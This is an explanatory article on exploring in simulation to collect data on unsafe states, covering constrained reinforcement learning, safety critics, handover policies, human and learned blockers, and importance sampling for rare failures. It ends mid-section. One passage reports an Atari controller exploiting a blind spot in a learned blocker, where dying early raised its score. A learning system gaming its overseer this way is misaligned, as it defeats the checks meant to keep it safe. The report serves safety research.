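# Exploring in simulation to gather data on unsafe states in safety-critical systems

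## What is exploration in simulation, and why do safety-critical systems need it?

Exploration in simulation lets a controller get into dangerous situations in a simulator instead of the real world, so that developers can learn from them. The simulator is a computer program that predicts how the system and its surroundings respond to each action. Engineers use this method for safety-critical systems, such as cars, surgical robots and insulin pumps, whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. The controller tries actions in the simulator, some of which end badly, and developers use records of what went wrong to train, test or restrict the real machine.

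A controller that learns purely by trial and error can discover that an action is dangerous only by taking it or a very similar one. As Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) write in *Learning to be Safe*, "learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states". We can't let a real car hit pedestrians so that it learns to avoid them, so the controller gets that experience in simulation.

Most learning theory is of limited help with safety-critical systems because it assumes that every mistake is recoverable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that trial and error works only where catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, is assumed to be impossible. Some theorists assume that actions don't affect what comes next, others that every action is reversible, and others that the environment resets at the start of each attempt.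 None of these assumptions holds for a car on a public road, but developers can reset a simulator after any crash.

### A robot beside a ledge

Suppose a small walking robot has to cross a platform to reach its charger, and one side of the platform ends in a drop. The short route takes three steps: onto the edge, along it, and off to the charger. The robot has a one-in-ten chance of slipping over on the step along the edge, and the other two steps are safe. The long route takes six steps, stays well away from the drop, and has no risk.

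The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is only the robot's position. An *action* is a step in some direction. A *policy* is the controller's rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always go by the edge" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at the start and stick to the result". An *episode* is one run from the starting spot to either the charger or the bottom of the drop. Lying at the bottom is the *unsafe state*, which means the developers have labelled it a failure.

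*Reinforcement learning* means training a policy by trial and error from numerical rewards. Suppose the robot earns ten points for reaching the charger and loses one point per step. The short route yields seven points when the robot reaches the charger and minus two when it goes over the edge, which happens in one run out of ten, so the average is 6.1. The long route always yields four. A policy trained only on these points will therefore take the short route, despite the falls.

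The developers could subtract more points for a fall, but then they have to decide how many charged batteries a broken robot is worth. Much of the research on safe learning keeps the two accounts apart. Each unsafe event adds to a *cost*, and the policy must earn as much reward as it can while its expected cost stays under a *cost limit*, $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

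Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward and $c$ is the cost. This kind of problem is called a constrained Markov decision process. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05. This rules out the short route, which has an expected cost of 0.1, but allows the long route. It also allows choosing between them with a fair coin, which has an expected cost of exactly 0.05 and earns 5.05 points on average. Because the limit applies to the average over episodes, a policy can satisfy it and still fall occasionally.

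The arithmetic above used a one-in-ten chance of falling, but a new learner doesn't know that figure. It has to *explore*, which means trying actions whose results it doesn't know. Ten crossings along the edge will pass without a fall about 35% of the time, so a safe run of ten is weak evidence that the edge is safe. A decent estimate takes at least a hundred crossings, and a hundred would break about ten robots. In a simulator, the same hundred crossings take only a little computing time.

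A learner's failures also aren't always limited to a few early in training. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained controllers to play Atari games and heavily penalized outcomes that the researchers had declared catastrophic. The rate of catastrophes fell but did not appear to be approaching zero. In Pong, this was probably because the neural network overwrote what it had learned about the penalty as training continued, and had to incur the penalty again to relearn it. When the researchers froze the network and removed the randomness from its choices, it stopped attempting catastrophic actions.

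### Two meanings of "offline"

People often call simulated exploration offline because it happens apart from the live system, but it differs from *offline reinforcement learning*. In simulated exploration, the controller still acts, and its actions have simulated consequences. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as learning a policy from a fixed set of recorded steps, with no further interaction. In the paper's medical example, a computer learns a treatment policy from the histories of real patients, because no clinic would let a half-trained policy experiment on them.

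Levine and colleagues point out that an offline algorithm cannot explore, so if the recordings leave out part of the world, it cannot discover what is missing. A log from robots that always took the long route contains no falls, so training on it cannot reveal the one-in-ten chance of a slip. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore states that the safety of offline learning depends on what the dataset covers. Exploration in simulation can deliberately fill such a gap, provided that the simulator models the slip correctly.

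Researchers can also combine the two approaches, because recorded simulation runs form a fixed dataset. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) collected two million steps from a simulated navigation task and trained a cautious starting policy on that data alone.

### From a suggestion to a formal setting

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists "simulated exploration" as one of six routes to safe exploration. It argues that the more of its exploration a learner does in simulation, the fewer chances it has to cause a catastrophe. The paper notes that training robots in simulators was already quite common, but that it "will probably always be necessary to do some real-world exploration", because no simulator captures every complex situation perfectly. It suggests that a system might be able to "learn about danger in simulation" and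 then act more conservatively in the real world.

Safety rules written by hand work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For example, a robot helicopter can have a fixed rule that makes it climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. For a controller that runs a power grid, the list of possible failures is probably too long to write down in advance, which is a reason not to rely on handwritten rules alone.

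A few months later a post on the AI Alignment Forum set out a similar division in mathematical form. Carey (2016), in *Online Learning 2*, credits the idea to Jessica Taylor. The model is a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options, or "arms", named after the levers of slot machines. Each arm stands for a whole way of making decisions. On an input $x$, arm $i$ earns a reward $R(x,i)$ and carries a risk of catastrophe $C(x,i)$, and its net payoff is

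$$M(x,i)=R(x,i)-\frac{C(x,i)}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the risk tolerance, a very small number. With $\tau$ at one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs a million points.

Learning then has two phases. During exploration, the learner may pick catastrophic arms and observe the results. Carey suggests this is tolerable if such choices "are simulated or just evaluated by human overseers". In the second phase, the learner must commit to one arm for deployment, and that arm should almost never cause a catastrophe. Only the final arm's performance determines the score. In the ledge example, the robot may fall any number of times in the first phase, and the developers judge it by the route it takes in the second.

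Exploration in this setting is free of harm, but it can still take impossibly long. Carey gives the number of exploration steps that a standard bandit algorithm needs as proportional to

$$K\left(b+\frac{1}{\tau}\right)^2\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

for $K$ arms, a largest reward of $b$, a permitted error of $\epsilon$ and a probability $\delta$ of missing it. With a tolerance of one in a million the squared term alone is about a trillion. The trouble is that dangerous inputs seldom turn up in ordinary use, so the learner waits a very long time to see one. Carey shows that $1/\tau$ drops out of the formula if the learner can draw extra inputs from a rough guess at where the danger lies, and if at least one arm carries no risk at all.

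These are strong assumptions, and the post calls them tricky to meet. Every arm needs a usable guess about its danger. The two phases must also stay separate, which would fail if a system managed to act outside its training simulation. The sequel, *Online Learning 3*, calls the clean split between phases an oversimplification and lets the learner switch back and forth. On an exploration step, the learner sees the reward and the risk but earns nothing. On a deployment step, it earns the payoff but sees neither. Some arm must still be free of risk. This is easy to arrange for a system that can avoid harm by standing still, but the post notes that a self-driving car in traffic can't do that.

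Srinivasan and colleagues used the same two phases with simulated robots. Failures are acceptable in the first environment, but there should be as few as possible in the second, more safety-critical task. They transfer a safety critic from the first phase to the second. This learned function estimates how likely an action is to lead to an unsafe state later.

### What the alternatives cost

A human supervisor can watch a controller as it learns and block each dangerous action before it takes effect. Saunders and colleagues tried this on three Atari games. A person watched every frame for the first four and a half hours, then a second neural network, the "blocker", learned to imitate that person's decisions and took over. Controllers without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the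 fatal situations were more varied, it cut the death rate by a factor of fifty, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker had failed outright after 16 million frames, when the controller happened on a corner of the screen where the blocker did not recognise the danger and dying early raised the score.

The greater obstacle is human labour. Saunders and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the time a person needs per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the blocker has to see. For Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The labour increases as the learner becomes safer, because catastrophes become rarer. If a controller runs into danger about once in 100,000 observations, the same job takes 110 days. For another game, Montezuma's Revenge, they considered treating a walk off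 a ledge as the catastrophe, and estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

Plaut and colleagues proved a related result. In general, a learner that can ask a mentor for help either keeps asking at a steady rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, then both the need for help and the added risk shrink towards zero. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies the case where no mentor is available and the learner's only safe choice is to abstain.

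Learning from human demonstrations avoids exploration, at least at first, because the controller copies an expert who stays out of trouble. But the copying is never perfect, and small errors compound. One wrong step puts the robot in a state the expert never visited, where the recordings offer no guidance, and further errors follow. Levine and colleagues give the best possible bounds. If the copy errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's own states, the expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps can grow with $H^2\epsilon$, which is ten for an error rate of one in a thousand over a hundred steps. The bound improves to $H\epsilon$, or a tenth of a mistake, if the learner may act for itself and the expert then labels the states it reaches, but on a real machine that means exploring again.

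The remaining option is to explore the real system cautiously. In *ActSafe*, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) have the learner build a model of the system that estimates its own uncertainty. The learner considers only policies that would stay within a limit on safety penalties under the worst version of the model that is consistent with the data. Among those, it picks the policy that leads where the model is least certain. The new data reduce the uncertainty, so more policies pass the worst-case test. Under fairly strong assumptions about the smoothness of the system, As and colleagues prove that with high probability every episode respects the limit. On two small balancing tasks, the method incurred no safety penalties during learning but ended with a lower reward than less cautious methods.

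The proof requires starting with at least one policy that is already safe, which As and colleagues suggest getting from a simulator or demonstrations. For their camera-based tasks, they instead used a 200,000-step warm-up in which violations were not penalized. All these tests used simulated benchmarks. Wendl and colleagues later tested a successor method on hardware, a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. The car started with a cautious policy from a physics simulator and fell back on it whenever the predicted cost was at risk of exceeding the limit. Over five repetitions, the car always stayed within the limit and roughly doubled the initial policy's reward.

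So cautious exploration often begins with a simulator anyway, which is one reason to treat simulation as the usual first step. Simulation is also practical, because a simulator resets after every failure, runs without supervision, and lets developers start the robot on the edge of the drop a thousand times in a row instead of waiting for it to wander there. The drawback is the reality gap, the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real system does. Saunders and colleagues expected the gap to be widest in tasks involving people, whose reactions to a machine are very hard to simulate, and they regarded those tasks as the most safety-critical.

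## How does failing in a simulator become usable data on unsafe states?

To gather data on failures, developers put the simulated system in a starting state and let the controller act until it fails or runs out of time. The program logs every step, resets the simulator and begins again, often for millions of steps in total.

### Running the loop

If the walking robot from the ledge example always starts at the same spot, most of its early data will describe the floor around that spot. Developers can avoid this by varying the starting state. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) do this with a cart that balances a pole and with a small drone, so that both encounter a wide variety of situations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) wanted collisions in their dataset,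 so they started a simulated point robot at random positions across its map. The robot had learned four styles of movement, and all four produced collisions from these positions.

The controller then has to act in ways that sometimes go wrong. In a small grid world, random moves are enough. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024), the agent explored at random 60% of the time while an obstacle moved up and down the grid. A robot arm moving at random seldom reaches a drawer handle, so its failures would teach little about opening drawers. *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) therefore added noise to sensible movements from a motion planner. *Guardian* (2025) automatically turns recordings of successful runs into failed ones. Very rare failures need a deliberate search, because noise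 alone almost never produces them.

After each step, a program checks whether the new state counts as a failure. Srinivasan and colleagues write this check as a function $I(s)$, which is 1 if the state $s$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. They argue that it is easy to tell that a robot has fallen over, but hard to write down in advance every condition that will make it fall. Developers therefore write only the check for failure, and the learner works out from data which conditions lead to it. Developers can also combine several checks. Bahety and colleagues counted a state as unsafe if any of six problems occurred: a collision of the arm, a collision of the base, a joint at its limit, excessive force, a lost grip or a dropped object.

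A yes-or-no label is the same for a near miss as for a state far from failure, so some projects record a distance to failure instead. *CrossSafe* (2026) uses the signed distance between the robot and the obstacle. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues use a number that rises towards zero as the pole's tilt or the drone's altitude approaches its limit, and becomes positive only on failure. Because these values change smoothly, a learner can infer that an unvisited state is probably dangerous if it is close to a known failure.

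The log holds the state, action, next state, reward and failure label for every step. In robotics, however, researchers frequently discard failed and near-failed runs or label them only coarsely, according to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026). The survey recommends recording what preceded the failure, when it began, what caused it, and how the robot tried to recover. *FailSafe* (2025) describes a pipeline that does part of this in simulation by storing each failure with a recovery action, after checking that the pair is valid.

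A failure normally ends the episode, and so does a time limit, which is 500 steps for the cart and the drone. The log must record which of the two occurred, because a run that stops at the time limit has not failed. The simulator then resets, either to a new starting state or to an exact copy of an earlier one. *SafeBranch* (2026) depends on exact copies because it pairs an unsafe action with a safer one taken from the same situation. With a physical robot, a person would have to restore the scene by hand. For hazards that can't be undone, *SafeBranch* recommends collecting the data in simulation or stopping the action before it happens.

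### The steps before a failure

Once the robot is lying at the bottom of the drop, its next action makes no difference. A record of such states would let a controller recognise a fall but not avoid one. The steps just before the fall are more valuable because a different action would still have helped. With legged robots, the mistake that leads to a fall can come earlier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) points out that a slight scuff of the foot may do no immediate harm and still leave the robot unable to recover several steps later.

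Entezami and colleagues show the idea in its simplest form. Their agent played 4,000 episodes in a ten-by-ten grid. They marked every recorded state that was followed by a collision within two steps, then trained a classifier to recognise these dangerous states from the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between them. The classifier was right 92% of the time, but its F1 score, which accounts for both missed dangers and false alarms, was 0.83 or 0.77, depending on which learning algorithm had produced the data.

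Next, new agents learned to cross three larger grids they had never seen. Whenever the classifier flagged a state, a handwritten routine took over and made the agent wait or move out of the obstacle's path. The table shows the share of training episodes that ended in a collision, for two standard learning algorithms.

| Grid | Q-learning, no classifier | Q-learning, with classifier | SARSA, no classifier | SARSA, with classifier |
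|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

The agents with a classifier also reached the goal more often. The method needs a hand-written safe routine, which is easy to write when the only danger is one obstacle moving in a straight line. Entezami and colleagues advise against relying on the method alone in medicine, because the classifier will sometimes be wrong.

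Developers also have to decide how many steps before a failure to label. Using a simulated four-legged robot, Ju and colleagues labelled every state within a horizon of $H$ steps before a failure, and weighted a state $n$ steps before the failure by $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma \le 1$. Earlier states usually count for less because it is less certain that they were already dangerous. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. A horizon of 50 steps tended to do worse, especially when the robot met strong pushes or rough ground, because the system became too cautious and interfered too often.

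As the policy improves, failures become rare in the new data, and a network that trains mostly on safe steps can forget how to recognize unsafe ones. Saunders and colleagues suspected the same kind of forgetting in their Pong experiment. Ju and colleagues keep unsafe steps in a separate store and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. Failures are then more common in the training data than in the robot's experience, so the network's output is better read as a risk score than as an exact frequency.

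### The safety critic

A fixed window puts the same label on a state that nearly always leads to a fall and one that happened to do so once. The safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues instead estimates how likely a failure is after each action. Its estimate $Q(s,a)$, for taking action $a$ in state $s$, satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. If the current state is unsafe, the risk is 1. Otherwise it is the average risk one step later, multiplied by $\gamma$.

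This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for learning long-term rewards, with failures in place of rewards. The critic is a neural network trained on logged steps. For each step, the program computes the right-hand side from what happened next and moves the network's estimate closer to that value. At first only the last action before a fall gets a high estimate. Later updates pass part of that risk to the action before it, and so on back through the episode.

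Take the robot on the edge of the platform, about to step along it, with a discount of 0.9. It has a 10% chance of slipping to the bottom, where the risk is 1. Otherwise it gets across and no danger remains. The estimate is

$$Q=0.9\times(0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0)=0.09$$

The previous step, which takes the robot onto the edge, gets $0.9\times 0.09=0.081$ if the robot then continues along the edge. Every step of the long route gets zero.

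Srinivasan and colleagues use these estimates to *mask* the policy, which means removing every action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)\propto\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q(s,a)\le\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The remaining actions keep their relative probabilities. With a threshold of 0.15, the robot may walk along the edge, but with 0.05 it has to go the long way round. A real robot has infinitely many possible movements, so the program samples candidates and discards the risky ones. If none is left, it takes the candidate with the lowest risk. In the experiments, this was typically an action that steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much more reward in that episode.

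The discount lowers the critic's risk estimate for failures that are further away. The paper's default settings are a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1. If a fall is certain to happen in seven steps, its estimated risk is $0.7^7$, or about 0.08, so the mask allows the action. At six steps the estimate is 0.12, and the mask blocks it. This does no harm if the robot can still save itself with six steps left, but a car sliding on ice may need more warning. Srinivasan and colleagues tune both numbers for each task during pre-training, because tuning them on the real task would be unsafe.

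The threshold also doesn't cap the total risk. Suppose the robot has to cross a similar edge once every fifty steps. The next edge is too far off to affect the estimate much, so each crossing scores about 0.09, which is below a threshold of 0.15. After ten crossings, the robot has a 65% chance of having fallen.

The paper includes a proof that masking keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic's estimates are exactly right, that the pre-training data cover every state and action the robot will later meet, and that the robot can get from every safe state to another safe state. It also assumes that any action that can lead straight to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold. The ledge violates this last assumption when the threshold is 0.15, because the robot slips only 10% of the time.

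### Why reckless data make careful actions look dangerous

The critic's estimate depends on both the action and what the policy does next. Early in training, when the policy is close to random, harmless actions can therefore get high risk estimates. Suppose the robot steps onto a square beside the drop. A careful robot would walk on safely from there, but an untrained policy walks off the platform a quarter of the time. Walking off makes a fall certain and has an estimated risk of 0.9, so the harmless step gets an estimate of at least $0.9\times 0.25\times 0.9$, or about 0.20. A threshold of 0.15 rules it out.

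Srinivasan and colleagues describe this as a dilemma. The critic needs varied data with plenty of failures, but it should evaluate each action by what a careful policy would do afterwards. They therefore train the critic on episodes from the masked policy, which may take only the actions that the critic's current estimates allow. These episodes then improve the estimates. In the example, a policy that no longer walks off the platform produces data in which stepping beside the drop is safe.

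These episodes go into a small store of recent runs, separate from the larger store that trains the policy. During pre-training, the program also tends to choose actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, so much of the data comes from near the boundary between allowed and forbidden actions, where mistakes matter most.

The code departs from the theory by taking the next action from the *unmasked* policy when it calculates the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. A new critic assigns a high risk to almost everything, so the mask would wrongly reject most of the safe actions that lead to more reward. The remedy therefore reduces the pessimism but does not entirely remove its source.

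### What the critic achieved

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, all in simulation. The first phase used an easier version of each task. The failure rates below are for the second phase only, with the critic in place.

In the navigation task, which resembles the ledge example, a narrow bridge leads to the goal between two pits of lava, a longer path goes around them, and random noise disturbs each movement. After 50,000 steps of pre-training, the agent fell into the lava in only 1% of cases while it learned. The threshold also controlled how much risk the agent took. At 0.05 the agent went around the pits, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge.

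The second task used a model of a small four-legged robot, which practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time during learning. With the same algorithm but no critic, it fell about three times as often. In another version of the task, the researchers raised the friction under the robot's feet by 25% for the second phase to check whether the critic still worked when the physics changed.

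In the third task, a five-fingered hand had to turn a cube, first by a quarter turn and then by an additional eighth. With the critic, the hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but the algorithm without a critic became better at the task. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the critic version's weaker task performance to an overly cautious policy.

They left tests on real robots to future work. Bahety and colleagues later trained critics of the same kind in simulation, one for each type of failure, and put them on a real wheeled robot with arms, which learned household tasks from a single video of a person. The robot tried movements similar to the person's, rejected those the critics rated as dangerous, and backed up when no safe movement was left. It attempted seven tasks, including opening a refrigerator and wiping a whiteboard, five times each while a person watched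 and flagged unsafe actions. Without the critics, 14.2% of the robot's actions were unsafe, compared with 0.6% when it used them.

The critics also blocked some harmless actions, so in some stages a robot that copied the person's movements succeeded more often without the critics. The simulated data were good enough to train a robot to avoid unsafe actions, but not to perform the tasks itself. When Bahety and colleagues used the data to train policies that carried out parts of the tasks directly, about one action in ten was unsafe and the policies did not perform the tasks reliably.

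### Training a separate policy for safety

A critic can only reject actions that another policy proposes, but a simulator can also be used to train a whole policy to stay safe. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) call this policy the guide in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*. The guide trains in a controlled environment, where violations are acceptable, and receives safety costs but no information about the task. It is rewarded for the distance it covers at each step. A guide trained without this reward was also safe, but it explored a much smaller area.

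When the real task begins, a new policy, called the student, learns to perform it. The student gets extra reward for acting as the guide would, and this bonus shrinks as the student becomes safer. In the better of two versions, the student controls the robot until the first unsafe event in an episode, and then the guide takes over until the episode ends.

Yang and colleagues compared this with other methods on three simulated navigation tasks. Their better version stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Only one other method did so, and it used an expert policy that could already perform the task. A single policy pre-trained on safety and then given the new task exceeded the limit as it adapted.

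The handover rule suits systems that can tolerate a few minor violations per episode, which a limit on average cost allows. It would not protect the robot on the ledge, because the guide would take over only after the robot had fallen. The safety result also assumes that an action has the same expected cost in the controlled environment as in the real task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guide may provide no useful safety information if these costs differ. They leave the guide's training out of their comparison, and argue that developers can spread that effort over many later tasks.

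The program by Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues hands control to a safety policy before anything goes wrong. At every step, it estimates how long the safety policy would need to return the system to a stable condition, based on the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. It hands over control if that time is too long or if the system would come too close to its limits. In both systems, random actions or no action at all soon lead to failure.

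The safety policies trained for 2 million steps on the cart and 2.5 million on the drone. A second policy then learned to reach various goals, also in simulation. The worst cart run had 27 failures in 500,000 steps, the worst drone run had 7 in a million, and some runs had none. Avoiding failures meant that the cart reached only about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a method that ignored safety. Stricter thresholds prevented all of the cart's failures, but it then reached far fewer goals.

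The number of failures depended heavily on the pre-training. One of the cart's four safety policies had no failures in three runs, while another had more than 25 in its worst run. Every time the cart failed, the safety policy was already in control, so the switch to it had come too late. In a typical case, the method's several critics disagreed widely just before the failure. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues conclude that the safety policy had been trained too little in those states.

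### Gaps in the record

Too little data caused the cart to fail, but it can also stop a system from doing anything. Quessy and colleagues studied a method that uses recorded runs to learn a "safe set", the states that a robot may explore. It needs both runs that reach the goal and runs that break the rules, because the rule-breaking runs show where the safe set ends. On the simplest of three simulated navigation tasks, the robot never learned to reach the goal if it started with fewer than 125 recorded runs. Each early failure shrank the safe set, and after 50 updates almost nothing was left, so the robot stayed where it started.

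Their fix, "optimistic forgetting", deletes the last 25 episodes from the data if the robot earned too little reward in them. With this change, 25 recorded runs were enough for the simplest task. Because the rule selects episodes by reward, it can also delete records of collisions, which is a drawback for anyone collecting data on hazards.

The variety of the data mattered as well as the amount. Quessy and colleagues compared 200 runs from a handwritten controller with 200 more varied runs from a policy that had learned different ways of moving on its own. The robot learned faster from the handwritten controller's runs, but after 50 further episodes, the varied data had produced a larger safe set and a more accurate picture of the surroundings. The varied runs took a lot of computation, since the policy that produced them had to train for 4 million steps. The comparison also covers only one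 small map.

Even a large and varied dataset can miss the state that matters. A neural network estimates risk for any state, including one unlike anything in its training data, and the estimate alone doesn't show whether the state is unfamiliar. Srinivasan and colleagues leave this problem open. Training several critics and checking whether they agree partly addresses it. Ju and colleagues do this, give more weight to the most pessimistic critics, and find that disagreement rises in unfamiliar conditions. Developers could also use disagreement to decide where to explore next, as Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest. But critics with the same gap in their data can agree on a wrong estimate.

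Missing labels are harder to notice than missing states. If the developers of the walking robot check only for falls, a run in which it reaches the charger with an overheated motor counts as a success. The critic then learns that the actions in that run are safe, which is worse than having no data on them. Bahety and colleagues name their fixed list of failures as a limitation. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) goes much further, with 36 types of failure and 15 outcomes, but people still wrote this list in advance.

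Developers who notice the omission later can sometimes repair it. If the log contains the motor's temperature, they can run a new check over the old episodes and retrain the critic. If the simulator never calculated the temperature, they have to add that calculation and collect the data again.

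## How are failures found that ordinary exploration almost never meets?

A simulator makes failures harmless but no more frequent. The walking robot slips on one crossing in ten, so a hundred simulated crossings yield about ten falls. But a good driving system may go millions of miles between crashes, so simply letting it drive in a simulator would mostly record uneventful travel.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

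*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) points out that showing with reasonable confidence that a car fails less than once in 100 million miles takes at least 100 million miles of random testing. Completing that distance without a failure is still weak evidence, because a car that fails at exactly this rate has a 37% chance of doing so. The chance drops to 5% at about 300 million miles, so 95% confidence requires about that distance without a failure.

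Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, give the general formula. If $R$ is the probability of getting through one mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed for confidence $C$ is

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years, and longer if the cars were safer. More common harms need less driving to test. Reported injuries occur at 77 per 100 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive only about four million miles without one to show that its injury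 rate is no higher.

Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but random testing needs just as many to find a rare failure. Researchers therefore direct the simulator towards failures. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often the system will fail. A method can be excellent at finding failures without giving a usable estimate of how often they occur.

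### Testing a hazard more often than it occurs

Importance sampling tests rare situations more often than they occur and weights the results to correct for this. Suppose a tyre lies in the lane on 1 of 10,000 trips, and the car crashes on 1% of the trips with a tyre. If nothing else causes crashes, the true rate is one crash in a million trips. Ten thousand ordinary simulated trips would include the tyre about once and almost certainly no crash.

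The developers instead put the tyre in half of the 10,000 runs. The car crashes in 1% of those 5,000 runs, which gives about 50 crashes to study. The raw crash rate is 0.5%, or 5,000 times too high. To correct it, they weight each crash by the tyre's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The 50 weighted crashes add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives one in a million, the true rate. Random testing would need about 50 million trips to produce as many crashes.

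In general, let $p(x)$ be the probability of a situation $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. If $c_i$ is 1 when run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate over $n$ runs is

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

This estimate is right on average as long as $q$ gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, but a poor choice of $q$ makes individual estimates erratic. Suppose the car can also crash, very rarely, when there is no tyre. Runs without the tyre have a weight of about 2, so a single such crash in a batch of 10,000 runs would raise the estimate from 1 in a million to about 200 in a million. Most batches would contain no such crash and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional batch would give one that is far too high. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026)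 proposes an estimator with a guarantee on how large its error can be after a limited number of tests.

The tyre example also assumes that the developers already know what the hazard is. Usually they have to find it first.

### Learning from weaker versions of the same controller

Uesato and colleagues find hazards by looking at what made the controller fail earlier in its training. They used a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which had to stay standing and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. The trained humanoid failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Testers would need to run more episodes than the just under 300,000 used to train it to have a 95% chance of seeing a single fall.

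The method starts with records that training already produces. For each training episode, the program saves the starting condition (the shape of the track or the humanoid's pose), how far training had progressed, how much random noise the controller was adding to its actions, and whether it failed. These records contain many failures because earlier, weaker versions of the controller fail much more often. The researchers discard records from the very beginning of training, when the controller fails constantly.

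A neural network is then trained to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the version of the controller. To find a failure, the program draws 10,000 random poses, or 1,000 random tracks for the car, and simulates only the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this until the controller fails. Ranking thousands of poses takes very little computation compared with simulating an episode from each.

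Estimating the failure rate calls for importance sampling. The program draws a random starting condition and keeps it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. A starting condition with a predicted risk of 1% has a 10% chance of being kept, and one with a risk of 0.01% has a 1% chance. The program then weights the outcomes to correct for this selection. Uesato and colleagues prove that the square root gives the estimate with the lowest variance when the predictions are accurate and chance still affects what happens after the start.

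In the table of results, the search figures are medians over five controllers, and the saving is the median of the five individual ratios. The target for the estimate was to come within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198 times |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes | 3,100 times |
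| Driving: estimate the rate | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes | 14 times |
| Humanoid: estimate the rate | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes | 34 times |

Finding a fall took an average of 77 hours with random testing and six minutes with the predictor. Including the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor, the search was 61 times faster. The speedup is smaller for estimating the failure rate, which requires sampling every kind of failure that contributes to it rather than stopping at the first.

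A simpler approach is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but it found none for one of the five controllers. That controller had learned to handle those starting poses but could still fall from others.

Better estimates also help developers choose a version to use. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at intervals during training. Reliability did not improve steadily, so the last version would have been a poor choice. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, which left no basis for choosing among those 36. With the predictor, the researchers selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing led to.

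All this depends on strong and weak versions failing in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate the ideal case with the formula

$$f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

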